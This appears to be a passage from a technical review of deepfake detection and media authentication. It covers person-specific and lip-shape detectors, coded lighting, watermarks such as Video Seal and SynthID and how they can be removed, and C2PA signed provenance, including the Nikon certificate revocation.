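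An update can also change the threshold a detector needs. Huang and colleagues found that adding more sources of speech improved how well the detector ranked real and fake speech, but could lower its accuracy at a fixed threshold. An operator who installed the new version and kept the old threshold might therefore get worse results, so each update needs to be checked on real recordings.

None of these studies retrained a generator against the updated detector, even though a released detector stays fixed until its next update and forgers can train against it in the meantime. Because BlenD depends on seams, a forger could try to evade it by smoothing the edge of the pasted face or using a generator that pastes nothing. The power law for ScaleDF doesn't cover forgers who adapt, because its test fakes stayed the same while the detectors improved.

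Nobody appears to have measured how long an updated detector stays effective, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, came with two slightly different versions of the component that turns its compressed output into pixels. Pandey built a detector to recognise traces of that component. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 100% of the generator's images when set up for the right version and 7% when set up for the other. A minor update to the generator's software could therefore make such a specialised detector useless.

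SimLBR was trained on fakes from a single generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and still caught 80.3% of images from nine generators at the same false-positive rate, though it caught only 41.9% from the generator it handled worst. A broader cue can evidently keep working across several changes of generator. Measuring how long it keeps working would require freezing a detector and its threshold on a known date, then testing it on each new generator as it is released, with fresh real footage each time.

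## Cues that generators are not yet trained to match

Retraining a detector helps only if its developers have samples of the new fakes or can guess their flaws. Other evidence depends less on the generator. A checker can compare a speaker with earlier recordings of the same person, examine how the mouth forms each sound, look for inconsistencies across a long recording, or add a signal to the scene during filming. Rewarding a generator for lip sync in general doesn't fully cover any of these cues. Generators could still be trained to match each one, but how much that matters depends on whether their developers can learn the cue beforehand and whether a forger can match it and still change what the person says.

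### How a particular person moves

Shiohara and colleagues' detector, ExposeAnyone, tests whether someone on screen talks like the person they appear to be. It reached an AUC of 94.4% on the Sora 2 clips on which most older detectors failed. Anyone using it must know who is supposed to be in the video and have real recordings of that person.

The detector first learns how people in general move their faces when they talk. Shiohara and colleagues collected 445 hours of real video, without names, and reduced each frame to 53 numbers, 50 for expression and three for the jaw. They then added noise to these numbers and trained a network to predict the noise from the noisy numbers and the speech, as in training a video generator.

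Next, training on the reference clips adapts the network to one person. It adjusts only about 528,000 new weights and keeps the existing ones fixed. With eight clips, this takes 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

To check a suspect clip, the network predicts the noise twice, with and without the adaptation. The score is

$$A=\frac{\text{prediction error with the adaptation}}{\text{prediction error without it}}$$

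The adaptation should lower the prediction error if the clip is real. As an invented example, it might cut the error from 0.50 to 0.45, and dividing the new error by the old gives a score of 0.90. On a fake, it might raise the error from 0.50 to 0.51, giving 1.02. The score uses a ratio because some speech is harder to predict than other speech, whoever is talking, so neither error could separate real clips from fakes by itself.

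The Sora 2 result is based on three people, for whom the method had AUCs of 98.6%, 84.7% and 100%. Each had 40 short reference clips, cut from four videos. These scores are well above chance, but three people are too few to show how well the method would work on others. Reference footage doesn't guarantee success. Two older detectors that also use it, ID-Reveal and POI-Forensics, scored 81.0% and 52.6% on the same clips.

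ExposeAnyone also averaged 95.2% on four older datasets. Without the sound, it still averaged 93.7%, so most of the evidence comes from the face. Better lip timing alone should therefore do little to help generators evade it.

It is less clear how much of that evidence comes from movement. In *MOTIF*, Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues (2026) trained one network on different parts of a 3D description of the face and compared test videos with reference videos of the same person. Across three datasets, the numbers describing face shape gave an average AUC of 90.4%, compared with 90.6% for the full description. Following the numbers from frame to frame, instead of averaging them over the clip, added only 0.9 to 1.6 points. A generator that copied a person's face accurately might therefore remove much of the evidence this kind of detector uses, without learning how the person moves.

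This may not apply to ExposeAnyone, which Affatato and colleagues did not test. Their software estimated face shape separately for each frame, so they suspect that the shape numbers also captured some expression. ExposeAnyone leaves out the shape numbers and assumes one fixed shape per clip. When Shiohara and colleagues skipped the step that separates shape from expression, the AUC on one dataset fell from 93.5% to 46.8%. But in the *MOTIF* experiments, even expression and head position averaged over a clip scored 88.8%, so ExposeAnyone may partly recognise a person's usual expression.

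Detectors like these can protect politicians and celebrities, as well as private people who supply a few minutes of real video. They can't help when nobody knows who the speaker is supposed to be. They may also miss lip-sync deepfakes, which keep most of the person's real movement. The final version of MOTIF scored only 63.7% on the Wav2Lip fakes in FakeAVCeleb but 97.2% on those in KoDF, so the weakness depends heavily on the recordings.

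Shiohara and colleagues set the detector's threshold for each person using the average and standard deviation of scores from eight further real videos. On KoDF, a threshold two standard deviations above the average gave 90.9% accuracy, and one three standard deviations above gave 86.4%. Eight videos is a small sample for estimating how much someone's manner varies. If the reference clips show only relaxed interviews, the detector could flag a real video as fake because the person is ill or reading from a script.

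*Watch Those Words* (2021) takes a narrower approach, linking movements to particular words. In its example of Barack Obama saying "Hi", the rotation of his head clearly separated real videos from fakes. The approach also covers real footage with altered speech, which a detector that checks only for generated images would miss.

Forgers could easily train generators to copy personal habits. ExposeAnyone's network itself generates facial movement, and anyone with the same public videos could adapt it to the same person. A forger could animate a face with its output, or use its score as a loss when training another generator. Shiohara and colleagues did not test either attack. Companies that sell personal avatars also have a reason to copy a customer's mannerisms. The cue may stay useful longer for people with little public footage, if they give the checker private recordings that forgers don't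 have.

### Whether the mouth forms the right sounds

Lips in a deepfake can move at the right moment and still have slightly the wrong shape. The correct shape for a sound also depends on the sounds before and after it. *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (Zong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-MIND, a detector for such errors. It needs no transcript and no earlier recordings of the speaker, so in principle it could protect anyone whose mouth is clearly visible.

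C-MIND takes two seconds of video, cropped to the mouth, and the matching sound. At each moment $t$ it has a vector $a_t$ for the sound and $v_t$ for the lips, and it combines them as

$$c_t=\big[\,a_t,\;\; v_t,\;\; a_t\odot v_t,\;\; |a_t-v_t|\,\big]$$

The third part multiplies the two vectors position by position, which highlights where they agree, and the fourth highlights where they disagree. A classifier then summarises the combined vectors over the clip and labels the clip real or fake.

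Zong and colleagues trained it on 20,000 real clips and 20,000 fakes. Some fakes combined unaltered video with different speech, while in others Wav2Lip redrew the mouth to match the new speech. Some of the replacement speech came from the same speaker, so that a mismatched voice couldn't reveal those clips as fake. They used fakes from another generator, VideoReTalking, only for testing. The table gives the percentage of clips labelled correctly.

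| Judge | Real clips | Spliced speech | Wav2Lip | VideoReTalking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-MIND | 99.1 | 95.8 | 94.2 | 82.8 |
| Version that summarises sound and lips separately | 93.1 | 6.3 | 82.8 | – |
| SyncNet | 25.6 | 79.1 | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| Ten people | 91.6 | 87.5 | 36.1 | – |

SyncNet flagged 80.2% of the VideoReTalking fakes, only slightly fewer than C-MIND. But it also flagged 74% of the real clips, compared with 1% for C-MIND, so its detection rate is little evidence that it can tell fake clips from real ones.

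The second row makes it less certain what C-MIND detects in the Wav2Lip fakes. The version tested there can't compare lips and sound moment by moment, and it missed almost all the spliced clips, in which the picture is real. Yet it caught 83% of the Wav2Lip fakes. It probably recognised redrawn mouths, and C-MIND may do the same. Results on the spliced clips can't show whether C-MIND relies on wrong words, because speech from elsewhere also has the wrong timing. A better test would be to have Wav2Lip redraw mouths to match their original speech. If C-MIND flagged those clips too, it would be reacting to the redrawing rather than to wrong words.

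Zong and colleagues acknowledge that C-MIND's decisions may partly reflect the generator. They did not test compressed video or recent generators, so it is unknown how well the detector would perform on LatentSync or a joint model.

A developer could also easily train a generator to match this cue by freezing C-MIND and using it as a loss, much like the lip-reading loss used to train TalkLip. This involves no trade-off for the forger, because a mouth that forms the new words correctly makes the fake more convincing.

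### The scene and the length of the recording

Some earlier forensic methods look outside the face, checking whether shadows match the lights in the room and reflections match the objects in front of the mirror. These methods need only prior knowledge of how light behaves. Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025), who cite them in *Noise-Coded Illumination*, argue that such checks will not last because forgers can eventually learn the same regularities from ordinary video.

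*Moiré Video Authentication* (2026) proposes placing a pattern in the scene, for example near the speaker at a press conference. The pattern produces visible bands, called moiré fringes, which shift predictably when the camera moves. According to the paper, current video generators can't reproduce this motion precisely. But the optical law is public, so a developer could train a generator on examples or calculate the correct fringes and add them afterwards. The method doesn't work on videos that don't contain the pattern.

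Longer recordings should give a checker more chances to find a mistake. If a generator makes a noticeable continuity error once every five minutes on average, at random times, a ten-second clip would have a 3% chance of containing at least one, while a 30-minute recording would have a 99.8% chance.

The best available evidence concerns short edits within real recordings, an easier problem than long, fully generated recordings. For *AV-FABLE*, Huang, Au and colleagues (2026) made 16,650 pairs of original and edited videos with a median length of 88 seconds. In half the edited videos, the changes cover less than about 9.5% of the running time. An edit may replace speech, add a sound, or alter an action or object.

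The detector uses the internal features of Qwen3-Omni, a general model that processes sound and video. It adjusts the features at each moment using their average and spread over the whole recording, so the untouched parts serve as a reference. It works without earlier recordings of the people shown and could protect an interview or a filmed meeting.

The detector's AUC was 96.0% on generators used in training and 79.4% on new ones. Removing the adjustment lowered the AUC on generators used in training to 95.4%, and lowered the average AUC on three harder tests with new generators or sources from 84.6% to 81.9%. Context from the rest of the recording therefore helps a little, but most of the detector's success must come from other information, probably including traces that the generators leave inside the edits.

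A fully generated recording has no untouched parts to use as a reference, and none of these results shows whether software could find contradictions across half an hour of it. Any advantage from looking for such contradictions may also shrink, because users want long videos that stay consistent. The editing tools in AV-FABLE already receive two to five seconds of the surrounding video, and the face-swapping system described earlier stays stable for up to ten minutes.

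### Lighting that carries a secret code

An event's organisers can add a signal that no generator has seen. Michael and colleagues make a lamp flicker very slightly in a random pattern that only the checker knows. Every camera in the room records the flicker, whoever owns the camera. The flicker marks the recording as real, unlike a watermark in a generator's output, which marks fakes.

Suppose that the lamp has an average brightness $l$ and the code changes it by $c(t)$ at time $t$. A point in the scene that reflects a share $r$ of the light appears in the video as

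$$y(t)=r\,\big(l+c(t)\big)+\text{noise}$$

The code averages zero, so multiplying the pixel's brightness by the code and adding up the results cancels the steady light and most of the noise. This gives an estimate of $r$:

$$\hat r=\frac{\sum_t c(t)\,y(t)}{\sum_t c(t)^2}$$

For example, a lamp with a brightness of 100 and the code +1, −1, −1, +1 produces the values 50.5, 49.5, 49.5 and 50.5 on a surface that reflects half the light. The estimate is (50.5 − 49.5 − 49.5 + 50.5) / 4 = 0.5, which is correct. If a forger inserts an object with a constant brightness of 80, the estimate is 0.

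Repeating this for every pixel gives an image of the scene as if it were lit only by that lamp. Inserted objects usually appear black in this image. The code also indicates when footage was recorded, which let Michael and colleagues show that a forger had taken the answers in a staged interview from footage recorded before the questions.

The method was tested in nine real scenes, including an event where an audience of over 100 people didn't notice the flicker. It worked with a light costing under $50 and survived compression by popular video sites. Constant movement, deep shadow and strong sunlight weaken the signal. Some edits that change only how much light a surface reflects, such as recolouring an object, are especially hard to detect. An analyst has to interpret the images, because a dark area may be a shadow instead of a forgery. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment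 Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) describes a related design that varies the colour spectrum of LED lights instead of their brightness.

Developers can't train a generator on a code that doesn't exist yet. But the code is less secret after the event, when anyone can study the published video. Michael and colleagues tried several ways of estimating and faking the code, and most left visible errors. Schwartz, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures (Extended Version)* that the code is unrelated to what happens in the scene, so a forger might copy the flicker from a real video onto a fake.

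VeriLight encodes a speaker's identity and facial movement in light projected at the event. A device films the speech and measures both every 4.5 seconds. It compresses each measurement to 150 bits, so that similar faces or movements produce similar bits, and adds an authentication code computed with a secret key. It then projects this information as a faint pattern onto a surface near the speaker. To check a video later, a service that holds the key reads the pattern, confirms the authentication code and compares the measurements with the face on screen.

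Schwartz and colleagues report an AUC of at least 99% and say that VeriLight caught all the fakes in their main test. It did worse on small edits. The AUC for facial movement was 98% when a fake replaced a whole 4.5-second segment, at least 90% when it replaced 1.35 seconds or more, and 72% when it replaced only 0.45 to 0.9 seconds. Removing the word "not" from a sentence might therefore go unnoticed. The system also doesn't measure sound, so new speech over the original video should pass.

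For VeriLight to work, the camera must stay still, keep the projected pattern in the frame, and be within 3 metres of the speaker unless it has optical zoom. Like any coded light, VeriLight protects only events where someone has installed it, so a forger can avoid it by setting the fake somewhere else.

Schwartz and colleagues also tried training two generators to match VeriLight's measurements, with full access to the measuring networks and an added loss for failing to match the real video. None of FSGAN's face swaps passed. DaGAN, which animates a face using someone else's movements, passed only when the loss had enough weight, and then mostly reproduced the speaker's real movements.

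A sync loss only requires the mouth in a fake to match the new speech, whereas VeriLight requires it to match the speaker's actual movements, which prevents the forger from changing them. The experiment used only two older generators, and a stronger one might produce movements that look different but give similar measurements. The forger's easiest route may be to steal the key, so keeping it safe matters as much as the optics.

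*Improvements to time bracketed authentication* suggests protecting the sound too, by having the speaker's voice control the brightness of a lamp. Anyone who replaced the speech would have to change the light on every object in view. In one experiment, the lamp's highlights and shadows changed with the voice while daylight lit the rest of the scene steadily. The link between voice and light isn't secret and a generator could learn it, so the protection depends on how hard it is to relight the whole scene correctly.

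### Challenges during a live call

In a video call, the checker can change the conditions and watch the response. *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination* (Gerstner and Farid, 2022) describes a method that changes the colours on the caller's screen and looks for a corresponding change on the caller's face. This needs software that controls part of the caller's screen, but no earlier recordings, so it could protect an employee who receives a call from a supposed manager asking for money.

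The caller's generator receives the challenge at the same time as the caller's face, so the defence depends on speed more than secrecy. The order of the colours can be unpredictable, but skin reflects each colour in a predictable way, so a developer could film faces under many colours and train a generator to reproduce the effect. A face swap may not need that training, because it starts with a real person in front of a real screen. A good enough swap could carry over the changing light, just as swaps carry over the pulse.

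An unexpected request, such as asking the caller to turn sideways or pass a hand across the face, works on a similar principle. A prepared recording can't respond, but if the caller is a live impostor, the request tests only whether the software can draw a profile or a partly hidden face. Success with coloured light doesn't show how often people would notice the software failing at this. Once a request becomes common, developers can also add examples of it to their training data. A question about something only the real person would know tests the impostor's knowledge instead, so a better face generator would not help.

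## Watermarks placed by the generator

Coded light helps a checker recognise real footage. A generator's developer can instead help the checker recognise fakes by hiding a signal, called a watermark, in everything the generator makes. Unlike missing blinks or bad lip timing, a watermark isn't a mistake, so making the picture more realistic doesn't remove it.

A watermark would distinguish a generator's output from real video even if the two otherwise matched perfectly. Viewers can't see the watermark, but software designed to detect it can. It can also show whose tool produced a file. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's image watermark, notes that even a reliable fake detector would usually leave the exact origin unknown.

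### How Video Seal hides and reads a message

Google keeps SynthID's image software private, but Meta has published the code and trained networks for a similar video system, described in *Video Seal* (Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues, 2024). One network, the embedder, hides a 96-bit message in a clip, and another, the extractor, reads it.

The embedder shrinks a frame to 256 × 256 pixels and condenses it into a coarse grid. For each of the 96 positions, it has one learned vector for a 0 and another for a 1. It averages the 96 vectors that spell out the message and attaches the result to every cell of the grid. From this it produces a faint pattern $w$, which the software enlarges and adds to the original frame $x$:

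$$x_w = x + \alpha\cdot\text{resize}(w)$$

Increasing the strength $\alpha$ makes the pattern easier to read but also more visible. To save time, the embedder makes a new pattern only for every fourth frame and reuses it for the next three.

The extractor gives 96 numbers for each frame, and the software averages each number over the clip. Each average sets one bit, which is 1 if the average is positive and 0 otherwise. If five frames gave 0.4, −0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.2 for one position, the average would be 0.12 and the bit would be 1, although two of the frames would give 0 on their own.

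Fernandez and colleagues train the embedder and extractor together. They damage the marked frames with random crops, rotations, colour changes and compression before the extractor reads them, so the embedder learns patterns that survive. The loss penalises misread bits and visible changes. Later, they freeze the embedder and train only the extractor, which improves the reading without altering the picture.

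SynthID also adds its mark after generation, so one system can cover all of Google's image generators. SynthID-O, the version for partner companies, embeds a 136-bit message in a 512 × 512 image. It checks for a mark separately from reading the message. Developers can derive the message from a secret key, so only someone with the key knows which bits to expect.

### The chance of a false match

The extractor outputs 96 bits even for a clip with no watermark, and some will match the expected message by luck. If each bit were a fair coin flip, the chance that at least $k$ of $n$ bits match would be

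$$P=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}$$

With ten bits, nine can match in ten ways and all ten in one way, so the chance of at least nine matches is 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. Longer messages make false matches much rarer. For 96 bits, the formula gives:

| Matching bits | Share of the message | Chance of at least this many matches |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 62.5% | 1 in 108 |
| 66 | 68.8% | 1 in 6,500 |
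| 72 | 75.0% | 1 in 2.1 million |
| 82 | 85.4% | 1 in 2.8 trillion |

A watermark reader that allows one false alarm in a million can therefore accept a message with a quarter of its bits wrong. If it compares the clip with 1,000 possible messages, perhaps one for each customer, the chance that at least one matches 72 bits by luck rises to about 1 in 2,100.

Gowal and colleagues warn that the bits usually don't behave like fair coin flips, which can make these figures far too optimistic. If the bits matched or failed in pairs, for example, there would be only 48 independent flips, and the chance of 72 matches would be about 1 in 2,800 instead of 1 in 2.1 million.

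They recommend comparing a file's score with the scores of $n$ files known to have no watermark:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of unmarked files that score at least as high}}{n+1}$$

If four of 9,999 unmarked files scored at least as high, $p$ would be 5/10,000, or 0.05%. This calculation needs no assumption about coin flips, but with $n$ unmarked files, $p$ can never be lower than $1/(n+1)$. Supporting a one-in-a-million claim therefore takes about a million unmarked files, and they need to resemble the files people will check.

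### Compression, cropping and re-recording

Gowal and colleagues added watermarks to 10,000 photographs and altered them in 30 common ways. The table shows the percentage of watermarks that three systems detected at the highest severity of each alteration. The detection thresholds gave an average false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Alteration | SynthID-O | Video Seal 1.0 | WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quality, such as compression | 99.99 | 99.98 | 99.4 |
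| Changes of shape or position, such as cropping | 99.97 | 52 | 76 |
| Several changes combined | 98.1 | 31 | 56 |
| All 30 | 99.7 | 77 | 83 |

Compression alone hardly affected any of the three watermarks, but combined changes removed most of Video Seal's marks. SynthID-O did far better in Google's tests of its own product, which used still images.

Watermarks are harder to preserve in video, because video compression discards detail that viewers won't miss, and an invisible watermark is that kind of detail. In Fernandez and colleagues' tests of an earlier version of Video Seal, the extractor read 99% of the bits correctly in compressed images but only 85% in compressed video. That is about 82 of 96 bits, still well above the 72 needed for a test with a one-in-a-million false-positive rate. When they combined compression with changes such as cropping and brightness adjustment, accuracy fell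 to 73%, or about 70 bits. A clip with that average result would narrowly fail the test, though some clips did much better.

The combined tests also come closest to showing what happens when someone films a screen with a phone, which tilts the picture, changes the brightness and compresses everything again. But they don't reproduce the flicker and fine patterns that a screen adds, so how well either mark would survive re-recording is uncertain. For audio, OpenAI's help page on provenance signals recommends clips of 10 to 60 seconds and says the company's tool may find no mark in shorter ones, which could be a problem with brief voice messages.

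### Deliberate removal

Random damage is an easier test for a watermark than a deliberate attempt to erase it. *MarkNull* (2026) reports that deliberate removal defeated SynthID's image watermark in a test on 20 images, too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

Theory also gives a reason to expect removal to succeed. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without clearly lowering the output's quality. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can judge whether an altered output is as good as the original, and can make small random changes that often preserve quality and together can lead to a wide range of other good outputs.

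The proof relies on the watermark's low false-positive rate. A watermark reader that rarely flags unmarked material can treat only a small share of good outputs as marked. An attacker who moves at random among good outputs for long enough will therefore probably end on an unmarked one. The attack works even if the attacker doesn't know the secret key or which watermark the developer used.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether altering text could remove three text watermarks. Average detection scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7. All three were below 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, though the first only just. GPT-4 judged the altered text slightly worse than the original on average. They also removed two image watermarks with little loss of image quality.

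One reply is that the theorem requires the new output to be as good as the original, but not to have the same content. A student hiding the origin of an essay can accept a different essay, but a forger needs the same politician to say the same words. The attacker can include those requirements in the definition of quality, but this leaves fewer acceptable outputs, and it may be harder to get from one to another through small changes. Zhang and colleagues did not test video, so it is unclear how much work their attack would take there.

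Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make large-scale attacks too expensive for anyone without access to SynthID's internal software. Zhang and colleagues agree that weaker watermarks are still useful, since they make misuse less convenient and can trace an unaltered file. But they expect removal to get easier as AI models get better at judging and altering media. The theorem rules out a guarantee against removal, so a watermark's practical value depends on how much effort removal takes and how many forgers attempt it.

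### Forged marks

A forger might instead add a watermark to a real recording to make it look AI-generated, perhaps to discredit embarrassing footage. The false-positive rates above don't cover this, because they measure accidental matches in files that nobody has tampered with.

SynthID's training makes each mark depend on its image, so a mark copied from one image is less likely to work on another. Gowal and colleagues also suggest storing a compact description of every generated image and accepting a mark only if the image matches a stored description. This would make forgery harder, but false matches would become more common as the collection grows, so the company might have to delete older entries.

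A watermark can also mislead when no one has forged it. OpenAI notes that its mark doesn't show how much of a file its tools generated, or whether the user uploaded the original. A real photo retouched with an OpenAI tool could therefore carry the same mark as a fully generated image.

### Public and private readers

A watermark is useful to journalists and the public only if they can check for it, but a detection tool that anyone can use also helps attackers. A forger can alter a file, check whether the watermark is still there, and try again. With enough checks, the tool's results could serve as a training reward for software that removes watermarks, just as a deepfake detector's output can be used to train a generator.

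Publishing the watermark reader's code and weights, as Meta did with Video Seal, gives attackers the most information, and Gowal and colleagues say it makes the watermark particularly easy to remove. A company can instead keep the reader to itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), only Meta and its partner platforms could read the invisible marks in Meta's AI images, so an outside newsroom had to rely on those companies.

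Google has compromised by letting the public use its *SynthID Detector* without giving out the software. In 2025, the detector was open only to early testers, with a waitlist for journalists, media professionals and researchers. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that anyone who signs in has been able to use it since October 2026. Users upload files to Google's servers to be checked. Google limits the number of checks per day and bans automated bulk checking. These limits slow repeated testing, though a patient forger could still check a few important fakes. OpenAI also has a public tool for images and audio, but only approved research, academic and similar institutions can check text for its watermark.

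If someone finds a weakness in a watermark, the developer can update the software that reads it but can't change the marks in files people have already shared. New versions of the software must also recognise the old marks, so they may have the same weaknesses.

### Open models and missing marks

Developers can't enforce watermarking once users run a generator on their own computers. *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) notes that the reference script for generating images with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, adds an invisible watermark. Users can get the same images without the watermark by deleting that step or using a different program.

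Some researchers instead train the generator to produce marked output, which is harder to switch off because there is no separate watermarking step to delete. But users who have the weights can retrain the model, which might weaken the mark. The same problem applies to deepfakes with sound, since users can also retrain open joint audio-video models such as LTX-2.3 and Ovi.

Among commercial services, SynthID is becoming a shared standard. It has marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026). The table is current to late 2026, except for the information on Meta, which dates from July 2025.

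| Company | What carries an invisible mark | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, video and audio | Anyone, within daily limits |
| OpenAI | Images, and audio since July 2026 | Anyone, within usage limits |
| Nvidia | Video from its Cosmos models | Anyone, through Google's site |
| Kakao | AI-generated media | Anyone, through Google's site |
| ElevenLabs | Unclear: Google announced in May that it was adopting SynthID | Not among the four companies on Google's site in October |
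| Meta | Images | Meta and partner platforms |

OpenAI has discontinued Sora and now has no video generator to mark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) mentions visible watermarks on Sora videos, but the company's help page lists Sora 2 among the models that its current marking doesn't cover. Many Sora 2 clips already in circulation may therefore have no invisible mark that OpenAI's tools can find.

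The makers of Seedance 2.0, Kling 3.0 and Vidu Q2 aren't among the four companies whose marks Google's site can read. They may use marks of their own, but the site would still return "not detected" for their clips. A notice on the site reads, "This is not a general AI detector."

A lip-sync deepfake can also carry a watermark only in its sound, if the forger clones the voice with a service that adds watermarks and redraws the mouth with an open generator that doesn't. Google's site helps in such cases by showing which segments of a video or audio file contain a watermark.

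### Reading the result

An invented example shows how differently the two possible results should affect a checker's opinion. Suppose half of a newsroom's suspect clips are AI-generated, and 20% of those came from services that add watermarks. If 95% of the marks survive, the reader will find one in 19% of the generated clips. With a 0.1% false-positive rate, the chance that a clip with a detected mark is AI-generated is

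$$\frac{0.5\times0.19}{0.5\times0.19+0.5\times0.001}\approx99.5\%$$

Finding a mark is therefore strong evidence that the clip came from, or passed through, a marked service, unless someone forged it. If the reader finds nothing, the chance that the clip is AI-generated is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.81}{0.5\times0.81+0.5\times0.999}\approx44.8\%$$

The newsroom began with a 50% chance that the clip was generated, so it has learned very little from the missing mark. If 90% of generated clips came from marked services, a missing mark would lower that chance to about 13%, which would be useful. But the 90% has to describe the fakes that reach the newsroom, and a forger who wants to avoid detection can choose a generator that leaves no mark.

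## Signed records of where a recording came from

Detectors and watermark readers look for signs that a file is fake. The opposite strategy is to authenticate real recordings by having the camera attach a signed record of how it made each one. Gazis and colleagues describe this as asking where a file came from instead of whether it looks fake. The record also helps people when others dismiss their genuine footage as AI-generated. Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft say in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) that a digital signature on the original file is the only trustworthy protection against that accusation.

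The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records Content Credentials. Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, started the work in 2021, and the coalition now has over 300 members, according to a paper by C2PA (2025). Generators can also attach these records to mark a file as AI-made.

### From the camera to the viewer

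Suppose a photojournalist photographs a protest with a camera that supports the standard. In the example in C2PA's specification, the camera first collects statements about the picture, including details of the camera and a thumbnail. It also computes a hash of the file, a number that changes if anything in the hashed data changes. A common method, SHA-256, gives a 256-bit number whatever the size of the file. The camera lists the statements and the hash in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold:

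$$h=H(\text{file}),\qquad s=\text{Sign}_{\text{private key}}(\text{claim containing }h)$$

The camera then embeds the statements, the claim and the signature $s$ in the image file. The hash has to leave out the part of the file that holds this record, because the record doesn't exist yet when the camera computes the hash.

Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate. A certificate authority issues the certificate to vouch for who owns the key, and C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it accepts. The viewer's software checks that the certificate traces back to a listed authority, that the signature matches the claim, and that a fresh hash of the file equals $h$.

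The newspaper now crops the photo, which makes a new file with a different hash. Its editing program checks the camera's record, notes the result, and stores that record as the new file's "parent". The program then lists its changes, hashes the new picture, and signs a new claim. A video cut together from several clips can likewise carry a record for each clip.

The newspaper's reader receives a chain of records but can fully check only the last one. According to C2PA's explainer, the original photo usually isn't in the new file, so nobody can hash it again. For the earlier steps, the reader relies on the editing program's note that the camera's record was valid when the program opened the photo. If someone crops the photo in a program that doesn't support the standard, the next program can still sign the result, and its signer also vouches for the unrecorded crop.

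### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the hashed part of the file hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it. The signed statements can still be false, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) stresses, so a viewer has to decide whether to trust the signer.

If a genuine camera films a screen playing a deepfake, the recording will still have a valid signature. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that software developers raised this objection to Apple's new signing system. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to prevent this by checking whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat picture on a screen. That check can't detect a staged scene or a false caption.

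A signer can also state something false. The owner of an ordinary computer can alter the program that writes the record and make it sign an AI-generated clip as camera footage. Young and colleagues consider signing in a company's data centre the safest arrangement, because the user can't tamper with it. Phones are easier to secure than computers, but Young and colleagues consider conventional offline cameras too insecure for high confidence unless they have a protected chip. Since version 2.3 of the standard (December 2025), a certificate can reflect how secure the signing device is, but viewers benefit only if their software shows it.

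An accurate record can still mislead viewers. In one of Young and colleagues' scenarios, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph, and the tool correctly records that it used AI. If a website displays only "AI-modified", the whole photograph looks fake. Showing the original thumbnail and the altered area lets viewers see how little changed.

### Why a better generator can't forge a signature

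A deepfake could match real video perfectly and still have no valid signature, because producing one requires a secret key. To reuse the signature from a real recording, a forger would need a different file with the same hash. With SHA-256, each attempt has a 1 in $2^{256}$ chance of matching, or about 1 in $10^{77}$.

Training can't improve those odds because a hash, unlike SyncNet's confidence or a detector's output, doesn't show whether an attempt is getting closer to success. Changing one pixel changes the hash unpredictably, so a near miss looks the same as any other failure. Forgers have a better chance if they steal a key, trick a device into signing, or remove the record and hope nobody notices.

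### The Nikon revocation and other certificate failures

Nikon's first attempt at signing failed within days. The company added it to the Z6III camera in a firmware update on August 27, 2025. Early in September, Adam Horshack, a user of the photography forum DPReview, used the camera's multiple-exposure function to get a valid signature on a picture the camera hadn't taken. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* notes that he did not have to break the cryptography. Nikon confirmed a fault on September 4, according to a customer notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, and suspended the service.

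Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the credentials on photos taken in that period no longer count as proof, so honest photographers also lost the proof that their photos were authentic.

Revoking a certificate has an effect only if the viewer's software checks for revocations. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported on September 22 that the available tools didn't do this by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his test images correctly failed. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the revocation to November and examines an AI image that Horshack had signed with the camera. More than six months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature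 as valid, another approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

C2PA recommends that the record include proof that the certificate was valid at the time of signing. That wouldn't have caught Horshack's image, because Nikon's certificate was valid when the camera signed the image and the fault became known afterwards.

Golaszewski and colleagues found other faults in the standard and its tools. An attacker can replace the trusted timestamp without breaking the signature. The hash in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro doesn't cover the recorded location, and when the researchers changed that location, an approved tool displayed the false one. Records also stop validating when their certificates expire, unless they have a trusted timestamp. An unchanged image from an Arizona election-office pilot passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although C2PA's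 specification describes a camera's record as valid indefinitely.

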